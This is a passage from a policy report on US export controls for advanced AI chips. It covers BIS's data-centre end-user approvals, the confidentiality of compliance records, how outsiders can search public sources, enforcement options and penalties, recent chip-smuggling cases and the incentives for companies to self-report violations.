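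There may also have been no approved operators for BIS to follow up with. BIS is not known to have announced the approval of any data centre under either version of the programme. Operators could have sought approval, since BIS invited applications in September 2024 and made the new authorisations available as soon as it published the January 2025 rule, so that companies that moved quickly could use them. But most of the incentive disappeared in May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the licence requirement that pre-approval would have replaced. After that, an operator in Malaysia or Brazil had no reason to apply.

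An operator in the Gulf still had a reason to seek validated end-user (VEU) status, because chips going there needed licences throughout. Yet the Commerce Department did not mention VEU status when it announced the approvals for G42 and Humain. This is modest evidence that the data-centre programme was not in use.

If any filings exist, confidentiality rules could keep them from the public. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, the government must withhold information it obtains through licence applications, required reports and investigations. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section also exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Commerce Secretary can release the information only after deciding that doing so is in the national interest.

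The exemption covers the approval as well as the application. Companies had to apply for VEU status through an advisory opinion request, and Congress listed both those requests and BIS's responses among the protected documents. Congress also protected information connected with international agreements, which could cover a host government's assurances about a site. So an outsider would not normally see an approval letter or its conditions, even if the operator's name was public.

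An approved operator may also have missed the deadline without telling BIS. It should have reported the failure, but that report would have been confidential too, so the public could not tell whether it had done so. There is no positive evidence that an operator reported a failure or hid one, and both possibilities require an approved operator, which nobody has identified.

BIS's decision not to enforce the rule and the apparent lack of approved operators are enough to explain the lack of a public record for January 2026. Confidentiality would matter more as an explanation if someone could show that BIS had approved a data centre. Until then, the claim that operators "missed the deadline" is no better supported than the claim that they met it.

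Silence would be weak evidence even about a known operator. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that an approved operator complied. Suppose also that 5% of compliant operators announce it within a year, while 2% of failures become public. If a year passes with no news, the chance that the operator complied is

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 79.5%

The outsider has learned almost nothing. The percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both kinds of news are rare.

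### The approval of TSMC's Nanjing plant

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did promise one public record, a list of approved data centres. In September 2024 it said that an approved data centre "will be identified by name and location(s) in the EAR", meaning Supplement No. 7, and could start receiving goods once listed. If BIS kept this promise, a data centre missing from the list was not approved.

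The older programme for chip factories shows why a missing entry isn't conclusive. BIS's 2025 notice revoking the VEU status of the Intel, Samsung and SK hynix companies in China did not mention the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. TSMC then announced that its Nanjing factory would lose that status on the same day as the others, 31 December. TSMC's approval "was never publicized", according to *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

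TSMC told reporters in May 2024 that it had received validated end-user status, but anyone relying on BIS's revocation notice would have missed its Nanjing factory. The omission also affected BIS's published estimate that the revocations would lead to more than 1,000 extra licence applications a year. ArentFox Schiff points out that this estimate did not include any applications from TSMC.

Under a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, only companies listed in Supplement No. 7 could receive goods under VEU status, but the TSMC case suggests that BIS did not always follow this rule. The 2025 rule made it easier for sites to go unlisted. Operators could show exporters their approval letter until BIS updated the list, and a UVEU could list its corporate address instead of the data centre's, so an entry for an office in Virginia could have covered a site in Thailand.

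An entry in Supplement No. 7 is good evidence that BIS approved the company. If a company is not listed, BIS probably has not approved it, particularly if the company has not mentioned an approval. Someone who needs to be certain has to ask the company or BIS.

### The dispute over Chinese-owned buyers abroad

The decision not to enforce the 2025 rule also left it unclear who needed a licence. Since November 2023, BIS had required one for advanced chips going to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes how officials came to disagree about whether that requirement still applied.

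The problem started with the January 2025 worldwide licence requirement for the strongest chips (category 3A090.a). A separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of those chips would have been redundant, and when BIS rewrote § 744.23, it kept its headquarters test only for weaker chips and high-bandwidth memory. BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. If that decision covered every buyer, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the strongest ones.

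On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS issued guidance saying that companies "must continue to obtain" licences for such buyers. The word "continue" reflects BIS's position that the requirement never lapsed. But according to Tech Times, Bloomberg reported that week that officials were arguing among themselves about whether the administration had left a gap.

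The January 2026 policy on H200s supports the position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which it would have had no reason to do if those companies didn't need licences.

The paragraph that BIS reportedly cited in May, § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), had been the worldwide requirement since the 2025 rewrite and contained no separate test for Chinese ownership. BIS was in effect enforcing it against Chinese-owned buyers and ignoring it for most others, and a seller could not have learned that from the regulations. Morrison Foerster also describe a "lack of clarity" during this period about which parts of the 2025 rule still applied.

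BIS has the better legal argument, because the published text required a licence for everyone and the announcement did not change that text. A seller that shipped without a licence could still argue that it relied on what BIS announced. A little over 12 months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance, although Tech Times puts the possible gap at nearly 18 months.

A checker who finds "no licence required" on shipping papers from those months should look up the buyer's ultimate parent. If the parent is Chinese, the label doesn't show whether the sale was lawful, so the checker should ask what the seller knew about the buyer and whether the seller asked BIS for advice at the time.

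### How an outsider can search

The quickest first step is to ask the operator. The confidentiality law restricts what the government can release, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own approval letter or report. An operator may have good commercial reasons to refuse, but if it advertises its approved status and won't show even a redacted letter, a customer or lender should not rely on the claim.

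The next step is to find out what the code required on the relevant date. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, can show the rules as they stood on a past date. For the January 2026 deadline, the relevant provisions are § 748.15 and Supplements No. 7 and 10 as of 15 January 2026. They show who formally had a duty and whether BIS had listed any data centres by then. Each entry in Supplement No. 7 also cites the Federal Register notice that added it.

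A search of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, shows when and how BIS changed the text, but the results can mislead. On 15 January 2026, for example, BIS published the rule on H200 sales to China, which amended part 748. Someone searching by date and part number might mistake it for an update on the security deadline.

BIS used its own website, not the Federal Register, to announce its two most important policy changes in this period: the May 2025 decision not to enforce the rule and the May 2026 guidance. An outsider who searched only the Federal Register would have found a rule that appeared to be fully in force. A search therefore has to include BIS's press releases and guidance, and saving copies is worthwhile because web pages can change.

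Company filings can reveal things that BIS keeps confidential. Listed companies have to tell investors about serious legal and business risks, so an annual report may mention a licence, an investigation or the loss of a large customer. American accounting rules also require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, though not necessarily the customer's name. The absence of a disclosure is weaker evidence, since a breach at one small site may not matter to investors. Many companies that rent out chips are private and publish very little.

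A request under the Freedom of Information Act will probably not produce an operator's reports. It would be better to request records that BIS created itself, such as any document stating how many data centres applied for VEU status between October 2024 and November 2026. The request needs to be for a document, not just the number, because the law covers existing records and does not oblige an agency to answer questions or compile new figures.

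BIS's reply can be informative even if it releases nothing:

| Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No such records | Nobody applied, nobody kept a count, or the search missed it |
| Records exist, but BIS withholds them | There was some activity, and the page count may hint at how much |
| BIS will neither confirm nor deny that records exist | Nothing either way |
| BIS releases a total | The best available answer, though it may leave out unusual cases |

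Congress can see much more than the public can. The U.S. Code requires BIS to give export-control information to a committee responsible for the subject if its chair or senior minority member asks, so the minority party can obtain records even if the majority has no interest in them. The Government Accountability Office also has access.

The committee cannot publish information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. Outsiders are more likely to find the questions, which appear in public letters and hearing transcripts, than the answers. A letter asking why BIS approved a particular operator is a useful lead, but it doesn't prove that BIS did. An outsider can also ask a committee's staff to request a total, which the committee could probably publish without exposing any one company.

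### What the public will see in February 2027

The same problem will arise around 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period for existing services to Chinese companies ends. This time BIS has threatened to act against operators that continue without a licence, so a decision not to enforce the rule can't explain the lack of a public record. But BIS has not required operators to announce what they do.

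Take the Singapore company that rents 900 H200s to a start-up with a parent in Shenzhen. Most of its choices would leave little for an outsider to find:

| What the company does by 17 February | What BIS probably receives | What the public might see |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains a licence | A confidential application | A statement to investors or lenders |
| Cuts the start-up back to 757 chips | Perhaps nothing | Lower revenue, or a complaint from the start-up |
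| Applies, gets no answer in time and pauses the service | A confidential application | A service interruption |
| Continues without a licence | Nothing | Nothing at first |

An outsider should begin by listing the operators that might be affected, using news reports, customer announcements and annual reports that give revenue by country. Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security are another source, which did not exist for the 2026 deadline. The bureau is accepting them until 19 January under docket number BIS-2026-0628, and anyone who files a confidential comment must also provide a public version. An operator that asks for a higher threshold or more time may reveal that it has Chinese customers above the current limit. A trade association's comment might show how many of its members have such customers.

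In the week before the deadline, the outsider should check the Federal Register and BIS's website for an extension. They should also save the text of § 744.24 as it stands on 17 February, because a later amendment could make it hard to tell what an operator had to do that day.

Large American companies whose financial year ends in December must file their annual reports by 1 March, so these reports could be the first detailed public accounts. If a company says that it obtained "all required licences", readers will know that it claims to comply, but not how many chips it may provide or to whom. First-quarter results in April and May may be more revealing, since an operator that stopped serving a large customer should have lost revenue. It could have replaced that customer quickly, though, because demand for these chips is high.

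If BIS received a Freedom of Information Act request on 18 February, its reply would be due by 18 March, 20 working days later, although agencies often take much longer. The request should ask for any record of how many applications under § 744.24 BIS had received, granted and refused by the deadline, rather than for the applications themselves, which the law protects.

If none of these searches finds anything about an operator, its compliance is unknown. A lender or customer that needs to know more should make the contract conditional on the operator producing its licence, or its usage records for the days on either side of 17 February.

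### Secrecy and published totals

Companies have legitimate reasons to want secrecy. A rival that knows how many chips an operator has ordered, and for which site, can estimate the operator's plans and costs. The Commerce Department made a similar argument in a case under an earlier export law, after a requester named Lessner sought the identities of licence holders. According to the court opinion, available on Justia, the department's lawyers replied that it had promised confidentiality and that the names, combined with other available facts, could reveal "competitively significant" information.

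Security is an even better reason to keep some records secret. An assessor's list of unfixed faults would help hackers, and the address of a warehouse that stores chips would help thieves. Secrecy may also encourage operators to report their own mistakes. A company that finds 40 chips missing is more likely to tell BIS promptly if its competitors won't read about it. Investigators also have reason to keep records secret, because publishing them could warn a suspect.

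These arguments are much weaker against publishing totals. BIS could say how many data centres it had approved, how many it had visited, how many reports were due and how many arrived on time, without naming any data centre. For the February deadline, it could publish how many licences operators sought and how many they received.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already accepted the principle of public reporting. In January 2025 it promised the public "timely updates" on how much computing power it had licensed for each country, and set up an online dashboard to show them. The BIS page lists its last update as 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Even an up-to-date dashboard would not have covered validated end users, because their chips did not count towards the country totals.

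A country's total can reveal how much computing power one company has when only a few companies operate there. Suppose BIS reports that two operators in Brazil have 47.5 million TPP between them. One of them owns 1,000 H200s, or 15.8 million TPP. It can subtract its own chips and work out that its rival has the equivalent of about 2,000 H200s. Statistical agencies avoid this by withholding figures that cover fewer than a set number of companies, often three. BIS could withhold the country's total and publish a regional one instead.

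If BIS had approved no data centres by 15 January 2026, it could have settled who met the deadline by publishing the total. A total of zero would not have revealed any company's business secrets.

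## What regulators can do when a check fails

When a check finds a problem, BIS can respond with anything from a letter asking for documents to a referral for prosecution. It doesn't have to start with the mildest response, and it can use several at once. Some of the strongest responses require no proof that the operator broke a rule.

### The responses in order of severity

| Response | Legal basis | Who decides | What they must show | Does the public learn of it? |
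|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for records | EAR part 762; § 748.15 for VEUs | BIS | No breach needed | No |
| Corrective plan | Supplement No. 1 to part 766 | BIS's Office of Export Enforcement | A possible violation for a warning letter, a violation for a settlement | Settlements yes, warning letters usually no |
| Added conditions | § 750.8 for licences; § 748.15 for VEUs | BIS, or the End-User Review Committee for VEUs | No breach needed | Usually no |
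| Suspension or revocation | The same sections | The same bodies | No breach needed | VEU removals yes, licences usually no |
| Refusal of further licences | Part 750 | BIS, with other departments | A risk that the licensing policy covers | Usually no |
| Civil penalty | 50 U.S.C. § 4819(c); part 766 | BIS; a judge first hears contested cases | A violation, more likely than not | Yes |
| Entity List | § 744.11 | End-User Review Committee | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Yes |
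| Criminal charges | 50 U.S.C. § 4819(b) | Justice Department, then a court | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | Yes, once a court unseals them |

Refusing a records request is itself a violation under *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS may therefore have an easy case against an operator that refuses, even if it can't show where the chips went.

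The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often sends a warning letter or takes no action for isolated or careless mistakes, according to its *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*. It can also settle without a fine if the violation was not egregious and did no serious harm to national security. The company then accepts training and other compliance measures. For example, an operator that had lost track of some servers might agree to check serial numbers every quarter. The company also accepts a suspended denial order, which BIS can activate if the company breaks the terms of the settlement. An active order bars the company from dealing in goods subject to the EAR.

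The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change or withdraw an approval more easily than it can prove a violation. Since 2011, its *Export Administration Regulations* have made clear that it can revoke a licence without a breach, including for foreign-policy reasons. According to *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, the committee must vote unanimously to approve a company for validated end-user (VEU) status but needs only a majority to remove one. A single department can therefore block an approval but can't prevent a removal by itself, although it can take the dispute to a more senior committee.

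BIS can also cut off a customer by sending its supplier a private "is-informed" letter, which tells the supplier that it now needs a licence for particular sales. The customer may not find out until deliveries stop.

Adding a company to the Entity List has a wider effect, because suppliers then need a licence to provide it with whatever goods the listing specifies, often everything subject to the EAR. The committee can list a company merely for posing a "significant risk" of acting against US national security or foreign policy, and it listed Megaspeed on that basis.

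If chips may be about to disappear, BIS can ask its Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement for a temporary denial order. The order lasts up to 180 days, and the Assistant Secretary can issue it before the company gets a hearing. BIS has to show that a violation is imminent, which it can do by showing that one is very likely, even if it can't say when. These orders appear in the Federal Register, and BIS can have them renewed.

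Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The U.S. Code sets maximum penalties of a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

### The removal of the chip factories

The removal of VEU status from the Intel, Samsung and SK hynix companies in China shows how revocation works. BIS announced the removal on 29 August 2025 and published the rule on 2 September. The rule took effect 120 days after publication, on 31 December. BIS did not ask for public comments first, and the law did not require it to delay the effective date.

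The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not accuse any of the companies of a breach. In the rule, it says only that the End-User Review Committee decided to remove them. BIS gave its policy reason in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), which calls the programme a "Biden-era loophole". No American-owned factory in China had the same privilege, and BIS wanted foreign companies to apply for licences like their competitors.

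The companies had 120 days to apply for and obtain licences. ArentFox Schiff doubted that BIS, which already had delays, could issue them quickly enough to avoid disrupting production. South Korea's government said it had been briefed in advance, according to *US Revokes Samsung SK hynix China Chip Tool Exemptions*.

BIS said it would grant licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. At the end of December, Reuters reported that Samsung and SK hynix had received licences for 2026 and would have to reapply each year.

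A company's removal from the VEU list is not evidence that it failed a check. A long notice period suits a change of policy better than a case of diversion. If BIS caught a data centre sending chips to China, 120 days' notice would give the operator time to take more deliveries. BIS would do better to make the removal immediate or seek a temporary denial order.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to *Penalties*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS doesn't have to prove intent. It starts a formal case with a public charging letter. If the company doesn't answer within 30 days, the judge treats the allegations as true, so a foreign operator can't end the case by ignoring it.

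Most companies settle. BIS's guidance sets a starting amount that depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company reported itself. Suppose the 35 servers missing in Johor went to an unauthorised buyer, and each was worth $300,000, or $10.5 million in total. If BIS treats this as one transaction, the starting amounts are:

| How BIS learned of it | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
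|---|---|---|
| The operator reported itself | Up to $5.25 million | Up to $10.5 million |
| Some other way | Up to $10.5 million | Up to $21 million |

BIS can then raise the amount if, for example, managers knew about the violation, or lower it if the company cooperated unusually well. A careless delivery to the wrong address would probably belong in the first column, and a deliberate sale to China in the second.

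A breach of § 744.24 is harder to value, because the chips stay in place and only the tenants change. The Singapore company that rents 900 H200s to a start-up with a parent in Shenzhen has servers worth about $34 million at the same price, so the maximum penalty could be about $67.5 million. But BIS generally values a lease by the lease payments. A month's rent at $2.50 per chip-hour is about $1.6 million, which would make the maximum about $3.2 million. BIS has not had time to settle which valuation applies under the new rule.

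The maximum fine for a paperwork failure is low because a late chip report has no obvious transaction value. BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, has asked Congress to raise the fixed maximum towards the $1.2 million that applies to arms exports, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). This would make little difference to chip smuggling, where fines can already reach twice the transaction value, or $600,000 for a single $300,000 server. It would matter much more for an operator that withholds a report because it expects the fine to cost less than reporting honestly.

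### How recent cases came to light

In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252,500,300, BIS's largest recent penalty. The case concerned ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon. BIS sent the company an is-informed letter about SMIC, a Chinese chip maker, in September 2020 and added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

Applied Materials applied for licences but didn't wait for them. It moved final assembly and testing from Massachusetts to South Korea and shipped the machines to SMIC from there. Its trade staff believed that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* that this test comes from customs law and is not part of the EAR.

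BIS counted 54 shipments and two attempted shipments, together worth $126,250,150. It fined the company twice that amount, the maximum, although it accepted that the staff had misunderstood the law. The company must also complete two audits of its sales to China, and it faces a three-year denial order if it fails to pay the fine or complete the audits. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their own investigations without action. This may be partly because a wilful crime is hard to prove when staff misunderstood the law.

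The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain in its announcement, *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), how it discovered the shipments. The size of the fine suggests that the company did not report itself in time, since a qualifying report would have halved the starting amount.

An inspection played a part in the case of ALX Solutions, a small Californian company. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with using the company to send AI chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that ALX had failed an end-use check in Singapore. ALX had also received about $1 million from a firm in China that was not listed as a buyer on the shipping papers.

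The indictment of 8 December 2026 added Shuwei Sam Shao to the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with replicas. Shao, the Chinese executive accused of working for Megaspeed, allegedly used his own companies to hide who was ordering the servers, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Another defendant, Yih-Shyan Wally Liaw, is awaiting trial.

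The table adds four more cases from 2025 and 2026:

| Case | Conduct, alleged or admitted | What is public about its detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chip equipment to SMIC through South Korea | Nothing about the first lead | $252.5 million |
| Cadence | Chip-design software to a Chinese military university | Nothing about the first lead | Over $140 million and a guilty plea |
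| Exyte | Chip-factory goods to a listed company within China | The company reported itself | $1.5 million |
| ALX Solutions | AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia | Failed inspection; payments from China | Charges |
| Janford Realtor | AI chips to China with fake contracts for other countries | Nearly $4 million in payments from China | Charges |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of AI chips, some relabelled as adapters | Over $50 million in payments from China | Charges and a guilty plea |
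| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China | Inspectors allegedly saw replicas | Charges |

Only Exyte's case has a clear public starting point. One of the seven cases includes a failed inspection and three include suspicious payments, but investigators may have found these after something else had made them suspicious. None has a publicly identified tip or informant. Tips may still be common, since prosecutors have good reason to protect their sources and Morrison Foerster lists whistleblowers among the usual ways that cases begin.

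Payments are still a useful lead for anyone checking a data centre, because someone has to pay for the chips even if a smuggler puts a false address on the shipping form. For example, a checker should ask for an explanation if a Malaysian operator's servers were paid for from an account in Shenzhen.

### Whether it pays to report a failure

An operator can halve its starting penalty by reporting its own violation. Senior management must authorise the report, and the operator must make it before the government has learned of the problem from another source and opened an inquiry. For a significant violation, the operator first sends a short notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. If it finds a significant violation and deliberately stays silent, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor.

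Whether reporting a violation makes financial sense depends on the chance of getting caught. In the Johor example, an ordinary violation could cost the operator $5.25 million if reported and $10.5 million if discovered. Looking only at the fine, the operator gains from reporting if the chance of discovery is above 50%. If hiding the violation would make it an egregious case, the possible fine rises to $21 million and the break-even point falls to 25%. Better inspections therefore make self-reporting more attractive.

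Under a policy it adopted in March 2026, the Justice Department generally declines to prosecute a company that reports itself to the department, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026) notes that the department's national-security lawyers previously offered less leniency in export cases. Reporting only to BIS gives no such protection, because BIS can refer the case to the department.

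In June 2026 the Department of Justice declined to prosecute the engineering company Bosch, its first such decision for a company in a national-security case, according to Paul Hastings' *DOJ's National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination*. BIS alleged 109 violations and halved the penalty, but Bosch still had to pay $36 million for what Holland & Knight (2026) describe as non-wilful mistakes. An operator's lawyers could use this case to argue for or against voluntarily reporting a violation.

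Self-reporting brought less benefit in two other cases. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that BIS fined Exyte even though the company had reported itself, and warns that companies may prefer to deal with problems internally if such fines become common. Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, reported sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer when press coverage was imminent. This was too late for the Justice Department to drop the case, and the company paid about $976,000 under a non-prosecution agreement, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

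A data centre operator's biggest deterrent to reporting a violation may be the risk of losing the use of its chips. Nobody may use, sell, finance or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. An operator that discovers it received 1,000 chips unlawfully therefore needs BIS's permission to keep running them. This requirement applies whether or not the operator reports the violation, but an operator that does report can hardly ignore it. BIS could reduce the deterrent by promising to decide quickly whether the chips can stay on while it investigates.

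Some reports are mandatory, such as the updates a validated end-user must give BIS when facts in its application change. It is unclear whether an operator earns the discount for such a report. BIS expressly refuses credit in foreign boycott cases when a mandatory report has already revealed the violation, but its rule for other export cases contains no such exclusion.

There is some evidence that incentives encourage reporting. In the year after BIS changed its disclosure policies, reports of significant violations rose by nearly 30%, and industry tips that produced useful leads rose by nearly 20%, according to WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*. Expanding export controls may explain part of the increase, since they gave companies more rules to break. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training has slowed while penalties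 have risen, so companies may now be less likely to recognise a violation.

### Revocation after the chips have arrived

Revocation is a much weaker threat once an operator has all the chips it wants. The Samsung and SK hynix factories needed a steady supply of American parts and materials, but a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year in the study of Nvidia chips, a site with 10,000 chips and no spares would still have about 9,775 after five years.

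The threat is stronger if the operator wants to grow. An operator with 10,000 H200s and an order for 20,000 newer chips could lose most of its planned business. Even an operator with no chips on order will eventually need faster ones to keep its customers.

BIS can put more pressure on an operator by adding it to the Entity List or issuing a denial order. Under the standard terms of a denial order, nobody may service the operator's American chips, which would make repairs and software updates difficult. Banks may also stop lending, because they can't easily claim ignorance after a public finding that the chips arrived illegally. These measures hurt an operator with Western customers and lenders far more than one that works mainly with Chinese companies. The second kind of operator may find technicians and money elsewhere.

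US law allows the government to seize goods involved in export violations, including chips, but American agents can't remove servers from a building in Malaysia, for example, without Malaysia's help. Fines are also hard to collect if the operator has no assets in the United States. BIS can make payment a condition of the operator's licences for up to two years, but this only works if the operator still wants licences.

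The US government may also hesitate to use its strongest powers. Cutting off a large operator would reduce American chip makers' sales and could anger the host government, and an operator that knows this may doubt that the US would do it. The annual licences for the Korean factories suggest that the US government preferred keeping some control over them to shutting them down.

BIS can avoid some of this difficulty by approving chips in stages. It could license 10,000 chips in four batches of 2,500, for example, and release each batch only after the operator has accounted for the previous ones. An operator that cheated after the first delivery would keep 2,500 chips but not receive the other 7,500. The threat would weaken again after the last batch, so BIS should carry out its most thorough inspection before releasing that batch.
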